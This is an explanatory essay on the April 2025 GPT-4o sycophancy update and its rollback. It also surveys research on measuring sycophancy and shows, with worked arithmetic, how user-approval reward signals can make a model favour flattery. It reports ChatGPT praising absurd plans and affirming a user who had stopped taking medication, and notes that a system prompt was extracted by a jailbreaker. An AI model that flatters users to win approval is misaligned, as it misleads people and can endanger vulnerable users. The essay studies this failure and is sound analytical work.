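# The April 2025 GPT-4o Sycophancy Rollback and the Value Choices Hidden in User-Approval Metrics

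## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default language model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released an updated version of the model on 24 and 25 April. Within days, users were posting screenshots in which ChatGPT praised absurd plans, applauded reckless decisions and told people they were geniuses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

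OpenAI called the fault sycophancy, which in AI research means a model's tendency to please users by agreeing with, praising or validating them more than is warranted. The company had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the update, and had then tested it on a sample of users, who liked it. By the measures OpenAI relied on, the update was an improvement. This raises the question of whether a company can learn what serves people by counting what they approve of, or whether choosing that measure already assumes that what people approve of is what serves them.

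Most of what outsiders know comes from two OpenAI posts and one newspaper investigation. OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In November, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others only on condition of anonymity. The accounts agree on the outline but differ on a few important points.

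### How OpenAI updates the model

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. Each update began with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to behave as an assistant. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to produce answers like those in a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rated them, and training made responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

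A score used in this way is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, which it says cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. The choice of signals, and of the weight given to each, shapes the model's final behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that defining the right set is difficult.

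The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed this out to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the day before the rollback. He said it worried him that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI lacked a training process that reliably made its models follow the Spec on sycophancy, and a test that would show when they didn't.

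The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had first tested separately, including ones involving user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

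This diagnosis is tentative. OpenAI called it an early assessment, did not explain what the primary signal rewards, and reported no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time. It was even less certain about memory, which it said made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time thumbs data had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. The 2 May post supports him, describing the signal as something the update introduced. But three days earlier, OpenAI had described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. Perhaps the ratings had previously played a smaller or less direct part, and the update was the first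 to give them their own reward signal.

### The checks before a release

OpenAI runs several kinds of check on a candidate model. One is offline evaluation, which uses sets of test prompts without live users. These evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI says it treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model is to people.

OpenAI also runs "vibe checks", in which experienced staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the new model and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and consistent with the Spec. OpenAI admits that these checks are partly a matter of taste and describes them as a way to catch what automated tests miss.

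OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a release. At the time they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, though they also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident invention of false facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. It tested potentially frontier models for further risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of these categories covered flattery, so a model that flattered every user could still pass.

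The last check is a small A/B test, which compares users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. OpenAI looked at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

OpenAI therefore used approval, meaning a user's immediate verdict on a reply, as one of the signals for training the April update and as one of the tests of whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should be expected to earn them in a trial. The good A/B result was real, but it was weaker evidence of a better model than a good result on a measure that had not been used in training.

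### The decision to launch

In OpenAI's account of the decision, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the A/B tests seemed to indicate that the small group of people who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, because some of the testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

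The company then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because of positive signals from the users who had tried it. A week later, it said this was the wrong call.

OpenAI called its testers' concerns subjective, but a thumbs-up is also a report of how a reply felt to somebody. OpenAI had many such reports from users and a few from its own staff, and adding up the users' reports made them look like a measurement. The larger number did matter, since a handful of testers may have odd tastes. But the testers were comparing the model with the Model Spec, while the users were saying whether they liked an answer. OpenAI later admitted that neither its offline evaluations nor its A/B tests were equipped to detect sycophancy, so the testers' review, which it overruled, was the one check that could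 have caught the fault.

OpenAI's first post, on 29 April, did not mention testers or a disputed launch. It said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said much the same in a public question session on Reddit hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat (2025), she called the behaviour unintended and acknowledged that overweighting short-term feedback was a mistake. Willison (2025) had found the first post relatively thin. He welcomed the second, and thought the biggest mistake it described was that OpenAI had let its evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

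The first post describes a technical mistake in training, which anyone might make with a new signal. The second also describes a mistake of judgement, made by people who had been warned but gave more weight to users' approval.

### What the New York Times added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe, and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily when they used it. The reporters attribute this finding to four unnamed employees.

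The return rate is the most important addition to OpenAI's account, which had mentioned only vague "usage patterns". The Times reports that by April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company. It tracks engagement (how much and how often people use a product) and, unlike a thumbs-up, includes people who express no opinion. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He said this was controversial because the company had until then cared about whether its demonstrations impressed people, and some colleagues asked why it mattered whether anyone used the product.

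OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company watches the number because people returning to ChatGPT shows that it is useful enough to come back to. HH fits that inference poorly. If the four employees are right, HH brought people back more often than its rivals did, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The Times is also more specific about the warnings. An unnamed member of the Model Behavior team said the team had found HH "off". According to the reporters, the model was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. The reporters write that performance metrics then took priority over vibes.

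This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing, though both could be true. The Times does not date the Slack channel, only mentioning it before describing the launch, and a discussion among colleagues may not have counted as a formal flag in the review. OpenAI's admission that it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" makes the employees' account easier to believe. But the employees are anonymous, they spoke months after a public embarrassment, and members of the overruled team have an obvious interest in saying they were clear at the time. If they did name the problem, the decision was worse than OpenAI made it sound. Even by OpenAI's account, people whose job was to find such problems noticed that something was wrong.

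The reporters are also more definite about the cause than the company was. In their account, teams examined the ingredients of HH and identified "the culprit" as training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI had written that several changes may each have contributed. The reporters' simpler explanation may well be right, and Jang's remarks also suggest this, but the 2 May post does not establish it.

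### Four days in public

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. In that Friday's *Model Release Notes*, it announced better timing for saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to make GPT-4o more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. It did not mention a new reward signal. OpenAI later called this a communication error and said it had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

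Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder reported that he soon conceded the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering too much, and promised a fix.

Users quickly noticed the flattery and began to test how far it went. CNN (2025) reported that one user described a made-up version of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. In this version, the user had sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT answered that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment", and that the choice was not wrong, only revealing. Another user asked about a joke business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT's reply, which Willison reproduced, called the idea "genius" and compared it to performance art. According to VentureBeat,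 it also suggested investing $30,000 in the venture.

The reply that alarmed people most went to a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual awakening journey. ChatGPT said it was proud of them and honoured their journey. Gerken noted in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the case when the BBC asked.

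Screenshots like these are poor evidence of how often the model behaved this way. People post the worst replies they get, some of the prompts were designed to provoke bad answers, and readers cannot check what came earlier in the conversation. The screenshots do show that the model could produce such answers in ordinary use. OpenAI's admission that the update made the model "noticeably" more sycophantic is better evidence of a general change. The company said the problem went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

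OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal both the old and new versions, which Willison (2025) compared in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one had instructions to be warm yet honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

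For a day or so, the system prompt looked like the explanation. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had found a fix. OpenAI later said that the old phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while the company replaced the model, so the fault lay mainly in what the model had learned. Changing the instruction could reduce the sycophancy but not remove it.

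The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the ChatGPT teams gathered that Monday in an improvised war room at the company's headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) includes a post from Tuesday in which Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that everyone was on an older version by late Tuesday.

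### Which version came back

OpenAI's two posts do not specify which version replaced the update, describing it only as "an earlier version" with more balanced behaviour. Press accounts differ. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that ChatGPT went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the replacement as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024.

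The Times is very probably right. In its release notes for 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had reverted "the most recent update". The previous updates were in January and on 27 March, so a return to the November version would have undone three updates and removed all the improvements OpenAI had announced since. The DeepLearning.AI article's mistake may have arisen because OpenAI had not yet given the March version a dated name in its developer API when it was released, so anyone looking for the last dated version would have found an earlier one. The article also states that testers "had been told" to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI wrote only that some of them were more concerned with it.

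The difference matters because on Sunday 27 April, before the rollback began, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, though he thought parts of it were very good. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) gives the date. "The last couple" includes the March version, so OpenAI restored a model that its own chief executive had just described as sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries draw the same conclusion, and they report that OpenAI chose the March version because it did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. For the second time in a week, the company had weighed sycophancy against better scores on other measures, and it accepted some sycophancy to keep the scores.

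Users were already complaining before the April update. Al-Sibai wrote in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable* that Altman's remark followed weeks of grumbling about the chatbot's relentless positivity. The developer Sean Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been mocking OpenAI's models for it "for months" and that the latest update had strengthened the tendency. In March, the Times reports, Altman and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG arrived only on 27 March, so at least some of those conversations probably took place with an earlier version.

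The rollback removed the last and steepest part of a longer drift toward sycophancy. It is hard to say how large that part was, because none of the accounts gives sycophancy results for HH and GG on the same test. OpenAI said it was working on further fixes, and it may have made some without announcing them, since it admitted that its notes on the April update had left out too much. But the release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, and that change was meant to make image generation more reliable.

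## What counts as sycophancy

Restoring the March version of GPT-4o was a better or worse compromise depending on what counts as sycophancy, and in particular on how much agreement or praise a case warrants. A transcript shows whether a model praised a plan, but deciding whether the praise was excessive requires judging the plan and, often, what the user needed to hear.

To call people sycophantic is to disapprove of them for flattering the powerful to gain an advantage, according to the Collins definition, one of several that Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. AI researchers have mostly dropped the part about advantage. As Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, recent work treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs because researchers usually cannot observe intent.

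Definitions of sycophancy still express disapproval through their qualifiers. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe models that follow a user's view even when it "is not objectively correct". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) broadly defines sycophancy as unwarranted agreement. Without these qualifiers, the definitions would cover any agreement with users, and models often should agree. Anyone measuring sycophancy therefore needs a standard for which reply was warranted in each case.

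### Three behaviours and their standards

Sycophancy is easiest to measure when a model abandons its answer after a user objects. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers with objections of four strengths: a bare denial, an appeal to authority, an argument and a citation. They call a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy, and a switch from a wrong answer to a correct one progressive sycophancy. The questions have known answers, which leaves little room for dispute about how to classify a switch.

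SycEval's overall score still needs care, because most of its roughly 58% rate came from progressive changes, in which the answer got better, according to *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark paper. A model that corrects its answer after a bare denial may only have been lucky, but one that does so after a good argument has done what most users would want. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the test at each stage of training and focused on regressive changes because the progressive ones are not clearly errors.

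Small choices in a test's wording also affect its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that models gave way more when the objection named a particular answer, and that this explained most of a gap that Fanous and colleagues had attributed to timing. Moving an instruction about output format also changed the results. The models gave way at every strength of objection, so the behaviour is real, but a detail of the template can change which model looks worse.

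Opinion questions have no correct answers, so the standard for judging sycophancy on them has to be neutrality between users. In tests that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022, an imagined user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question in politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The tests measure how often the model takes the user's side. If the imagined users were evenly divided, a model that ignored their biographies would side with them about half the time. Yang and colleagues found that the finished versions of three open models sided with the user 92 to 94% of the time.

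Yang and colleagues discarded replies without a clear stance, including those that set out both positions and picked neither, which would be neutral in the everyday sense. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) warn that tests built on user biographies may mistake personalisation for sycophancy. A model that suggests different recipes to a vegetarian has adapted to the user's beliefs without flattering them. A model that changes its view of taxation to suit the user is harder to excuse, though the user's values can affect which policy suits them.

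Neither test fits the replies that embarrassed OpenAI in April. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It defines social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures whether replies to people seeking advice reassure the user without criticism (validation), hedge instead of giving direct guidance (indirectness), and accept a questionable premise in the request (framing).

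Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy by comparing models' replies with people's. On 3,027 open-ended questions about personal life, the eight models tested offered emotional validation in an average of 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers. On average, they also used indirect language in 87% of replies, compared with 20%, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When forum users had judged the poster to be at fault, the models said the poster was not at fault in 42% of cases on average. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o commended their intention to clean up.

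This standard is the least firm of the three. Cheng and colleagues say they do not treat the human replies to open-ended questions as the truth, and for the Reddit posts they relied on the verdict in the top comment. People who advise strangers online may be blunter than a good friend, so some of the gap probably reflects a difference in manners. One reply the paper lists as sycophantic tells a user worried about an unanswered text that the anxiety is understandable and that they are not alone, which may be padding but is hard to call false.

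The three scores are not interchangeable. The finished models that Yang and colleagues tested gave up correct answers in 43 to 68% of cases and scored 74 to 87% on ELEPHANT, and these percentages measure different things against different baselines. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. But Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, which may partly explain the reversal. Syco-bench, a set of four tests described in the *PARROT* paper, provides better evidence, with scores that correlated with each other at less than 0.3.

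Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on an outside standard. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) has a model judge the same actions twice, first as a stranger's and then as the user's, and counts a change of verdict as sycophancy. This method catches favouritism and ignores differences of style, but it would miss a model that was too lenient with everyone.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a test that defines the right stance in advance. It measures how many turns pass before a model departs from the "expected" reply in a five-turn conversation. GPT-4o averaged 4.67 turns when it had to defend an assigned position in a debate, but only 1.23 when it had to challenge a stereotype hidden in the user's question. Few people would object to expecting a model to challenge stereotypes,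 but that is an ethical standard that nobody could have derived from the transcripts.

### Warmth, tact and changing one's mind

A usable standard must also exclude behaviour that only resembles sycophancy, but experts disagree about when tact becomes sycophantic. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly agreed that flattery, unwarranted praise and bending towards a user's opinions count as sycophancy, but they were divided over softened feedback, a deferential tone and the avoidance of criticism.

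In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) distinguish sycophancy from warmth by scoring each conversation twice, once for whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and once for whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respects the user's choices. In their example, a user believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it by friends. A model that agrees in order to soothe the user is sycophantic. A model that lectures the user on physics and ignores the humiliation falls into what the researchers call the paternalism trap. A model can be warm about the humiliation and still say plainly that the earth is round.

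Their rules also give a workable test for tact: the user should be able to find the model's conclusion. Suppose a team lead asks for comments on a complaint that accuses a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, with no evidence of intent. The model can object politely, but it fails if it opens by saying that the draft looks good and then buries the objection among minor edits. Encouragement is different when the user asks for it, because the user knows what kind of answer to expect. For example, a runner who asks for a pep talk before a marathon does not take it as a forecast of her time.

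Pulipaka and colleagues criticise ELEPHANT for counting warranted warmth as failure. They found that the eight models they tested tended either to yield under sustained pressure or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold. Language models wrote the scenarios, played the users and graded the replies, so this finding depends heavily on how well those models applied the rules. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a lower sycophancy score always means a better assistant.

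Batzner and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that flattery is something people perceive, yet none of the measurements they reviewed asked people whether they perceived it. They suggest that researchers who leave perception out should use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias". Rehani and colleagues have since partly addressed this objection. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else, then rated the chatbot. Their ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. They also rated chatbots that seemed more sycophantic as more empathetic.

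Perception is useful evidence of sycophancy, but it can't be the only standard. These readers were onlookers, and someone enjoying the flattery may be less likely to notice it. One item on the scale measures whether the chatbot supported the other person's viewpoint, so a chatbot that supported a correct viewpoint would also score higher. Rehani and colleagues dropped the comparison with the truth, which let them study conversations that have no right answer but left them unable to tell deserved agreement from undeserved.

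Sycophancy also differs from rational updating, which means changing an answer because the user has supplied a good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, starting with a question that has a known answer. If the model answers correctly, the user claims a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason. The share of correct answers that the model then abandons is its rate of unsupported yielding. If the model answers incorrectly, it receives a reference note containing relevant evidence, and the share of wrong answers that it corrects is its rate of rational updating. A good model has a low rate of unsupported yielding and a high rate of rational updating.

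The four small open models tested had average yielding rates of 17 to 74%, and they corrected 54 to 64% of their wrong answers after seeing the note. When the same note was presented as the user's own claim, the correction rate fell by 7 to 15 points in every model. Training models to resist pressure often reduced correction further. On a set of fact-checking questions, it cut unsupported yielding in Llama 3.1 by 33 points, but it also cut rational updating by about 50 points. Training for both resistance to pressure and rational updating reduced the conflict between them but did not remove it. It is unknown whether this holds for models as large as those in ChatGPT, but a developer who tests only for yielding could make a model less responsive to valid corrections and record the change as progress.

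### What OpenAI had asked of its models

The Model Spec in force when the update came out, dated 11 April (OpenAI, 2025), had a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic", which said that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may empathise with the user's view, but it should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" leaves room for the assistant to change its stance for good reasons. On subjective questions, such as a request to critique someone's work, it should act as a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise".

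OpenAI's examples show what it counts as sycophancy more clearly than its rule does. In one, a user shares a haiku about a McDonald's meal in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. OpenAI approved a reply that warmly praises the poem and suggests experimenting with the pattern, but rejected an almost equally warm reply that doesn't mention the pattern. In another, a user shares a definition of the electoral college and says the definition seems "kind of bad". OpenAI labelled as sycophantic a reply that contradicts the user and calls the definition great. OpenAI objected to praise that gave the user no useful feedback, even when the reply disagreed with the user.

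The rule was also a default that users could change. OpenAI had placed it at the "user" level, alongside its rule against lying. In the passage on lying, OpenAI explained that explicit instructions can override a user-level principle but implicit ones cannot. It also banned the white lies people tell to make one another feel better.

### Four cases

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan and the model calls it brilliant, much as ChatGPT called the idea of selling excrement on a stick genius. Calling that reply sycophantic assumes that the plan will probably fail and that the user would rather know this than enjoy the compliment. The second assumption is safe for nearly everyone who sincerely asks for an opinion on a business, because they want the business to succeed. The first is a forecast and may be wrong. If the model honestly overrated the plan, it made a mistake, but if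 it would have criticised the same plan from a stranger, it flattered the user. If the user was joking, the model may simply have been playing along, and a single screenshot is not enough to tell whether the praise was a mistake, flattery or part of the joke.

A grieving user is a harder case. A man whose mother has died might write that he should have made her see a doctor sooner, plainly wanting comfort. Telling him that his regret shows how much he loved her counts as warmth under the *FIGS* rules, although ELEPHANT might count it as validation. But OpenAI's rules forbade telling him that an earlier appointment would have changed nothing if the model had no basis for saying so. In the rules' example, a user who had cheated on his girlfriend asked whether she would forgive him, and the model was not supposed to promise that she would.

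Anyone who calls the false comfort sycophantic must assume that an accurate picture of his mother's death is part of what is good for the man, and that it matters more than his relief that night. Many people who have sat with the bereaved would disagree, at least about the first week. A model can often avoid the choice by comforting him without making medical claims. It can't always, because tact sometimes means deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding, and the Model Spec also treated that as a kind of lie.

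Suppose a woman is about to read a poem at her sister's wedding and asks the model to tell her only what is good about it. Praise for the poem's real strengths does not mislead her, because she knows the model is leaving out its criticism. OpenAI had let explicit requests like hers override the default, but not unspoken wishes like the bereaved man's. Calling the reply sycophantic requires assuming that criticism is good for her whether or not she wants it, or that she is a poor judge of what she needs. Either assumption is hard to defend an hour before the wedding, but easier if she is about to pay to have a book of her poems printed, or has asked for nothing but praise every day for a year. If the model invents merits, it goes beyond what she asked for.

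In the last case, the user wants affirmation for something that is harming them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. We can't judge this reply by the user's stated wishes, because those wishes are what is in doubt. To call it sycophantic, we have to assume that health and a grip on reality are good for this person even while they reject treatment. That is a larger assumption than the business plan case required, but the verdict is at least as secure, because almost nobody who cares about the user would dispute it.

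Approving of a user's decision to stop taking a drug is less clearly sycophantic if the user stopped because of side effects, after talking to a doctor. ELEPHANT includes a similarly arguable case. A longboarder who had had some bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, which ELEPHANT presents as sycophantic because the answer accepts the user's premise. The human adviser replied that fear is a valuable friend. Preferring the human's answer on the longboarder's behalf means assuming that avoiding injury matters more to a good life than the sport does, and plenty of adults live by the opposite view. But a model can leave that decision to the longboarder and still point out the risk of being hit by a car.

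## How user ratings change a model's behaviour

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but not whether the reply was right or merely agreed with her. To turn thumbs-up clicks into the kind of reward signal that OpenAI added to the April update, a developer collects ratings, trains a second model to predict them, combines its predictions with other scores, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. Each of these steps can make the chatbot more likely to flatter users.

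### From a click to a score

ChatGPT's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and sometimes ChatGPT shows them two replies and asks which they prefer. Thumbs ratings are voluntary, so the raters are self-selected, and someone who chats all day has many more chances to rate replies than someone who asks one question a week. OpenAI defended these ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its account of the update doesn't give the share of replies that users rate or describe the people who rate them.

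Thumbs ratings can badly misrepresent what users think, because many users don't rate replies. In an invented example, 1,000 people receive a flattering reply, another 1,000 receive a candid one, and 700 in each group are glad of what they got. Flattery delights people, so 5% of the 700 click thumbs-up, while only 1% of the other 300 click thumbs-down. That makes 35 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, or 92% positive. People who like the candid reply are only mildly pleased, while those who dislike it are upset, so 1% of the 700 click thumbs-up and 5% of the 300 click thumbs-down. That makes 7 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, or 32% positive, even though just as many people valued the reply. Asking users to choose between two replies reduces the problem, because the question also reaches people who would never click a thumb, but it still misses those who ignore it.

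Users have rated only replies they have already seen, but training produces new ones. Developers therefore train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a reply and estimates how much people would like the reply. For choices between two replies, the usual method gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores gives the predicted chance that people will prefer one to the other. The difference is zero if people split evenly, about 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3) if 70% prefer one reply, and about 2.2 if 90% do. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a developer can predict the chance of a thumbs-up. OpenAI has not described its own predictor.

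A reward model learns whatever features liked replies tend to share, and agreement may be one of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a bias towards agreement can arise even when the ratings cover both sides of an issue, because it favours whichever side the user has taken. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for this kind of training.) A reward model trained on ratings from equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users would not learn to favour either wing, but it could still learn to reward agreement.

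### How the weight decides between two replies

OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. An invented example shows what the weight does. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.70 and the flattering one 0.50. The reward model that predicts thumbs-up scores them 0.40 and 0.80. If thumbs-up has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

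- candid: 0.70 × (1 − *w*) + 0.40 × *w* = 0.70 − 0.30*w*
- flattering: 0.50 × (1 − *w*) + 0.80 × *w* = 0.50 + 0.30*w*

The flattering reply wins once 0.60*w* exceeds 0.20, which means once *w* exceeds one third. Raising *w* past that point changes only how much of the primary signal the developer will give up for user approval. The replies and the accuracy of both signals stay the same. The primary signal still scores the candid reply higher, and users still prefer the flattering one.

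This is probably what OpenAI meant when it said that the changes in the April update had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The primary signal can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. If the developer leaves that weight at 1 and adds thumbs-up with a weight of 0.5, the two replies tie, as they do when *w* is one third. With any more weight on thumbs-up, the flattering reply scores higher.

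The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI suspected. Suppose two changes each add a signal with a weight of 0.2, and both signals score the replies the same way thumbs-up does. With either change alone, the candid reply wins 0.64 to 0.56. With both, the signals' combined weight is 0.4 and the flattering reply wins 0.62 to 0.58, a reversal that testing each change separately would not reveal.

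The tipping point also depends on the question. It equals the primary signal's scoring margin for candour divided by the sum of that margin and the users' margin for flattery, which in the example is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.40). If the primary signal mainly rewarded correct answers, it would score candour well above flattery on a sum or a historical date, but it might score a candid and a flattering opinion of a haiku almost equally. If the candid opinion scored only 0.02 higher, flattery would win with a weight of just 5% on thumbs-up. This is conjecture, but it would help to explain why so many of the April screenshots involved plans, feelings and self-image.

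### How a small lead becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities of all the replies a model might give, rather than switching the model to whichever reply scores higher. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The new probability of a reply is then proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward). A larger β means training pushes harder and the model can move further from where it started.

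In the business plan example, suppose the model gave the flattering reply 10% of the time and the candid one 90% before this stage. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.65 to 0.55, and training multiplies its odds by exp(β × 0.10). With this same lead, its share rises from 10% to 23% when β is 10, to 69% when β is 30, and to 94% when β is 50. The table gives the flattering reply's share after training for several weights.

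| Weight on thumbs-up | Flattering reply's lead | Share when β = 10 | Share when β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4 | +0.04 | 14% | 27% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 23% | 69% |

The thumbs-up signal makes flattery more common even below the tipping point. With a weight of 0.2 and a β of 30, the candid reply still scores higher and training still reduces flattery, but flattery ends up about 36 times as common as it would have been without the signal. A developer who only checked whether flattery had fallen during training would miss this.

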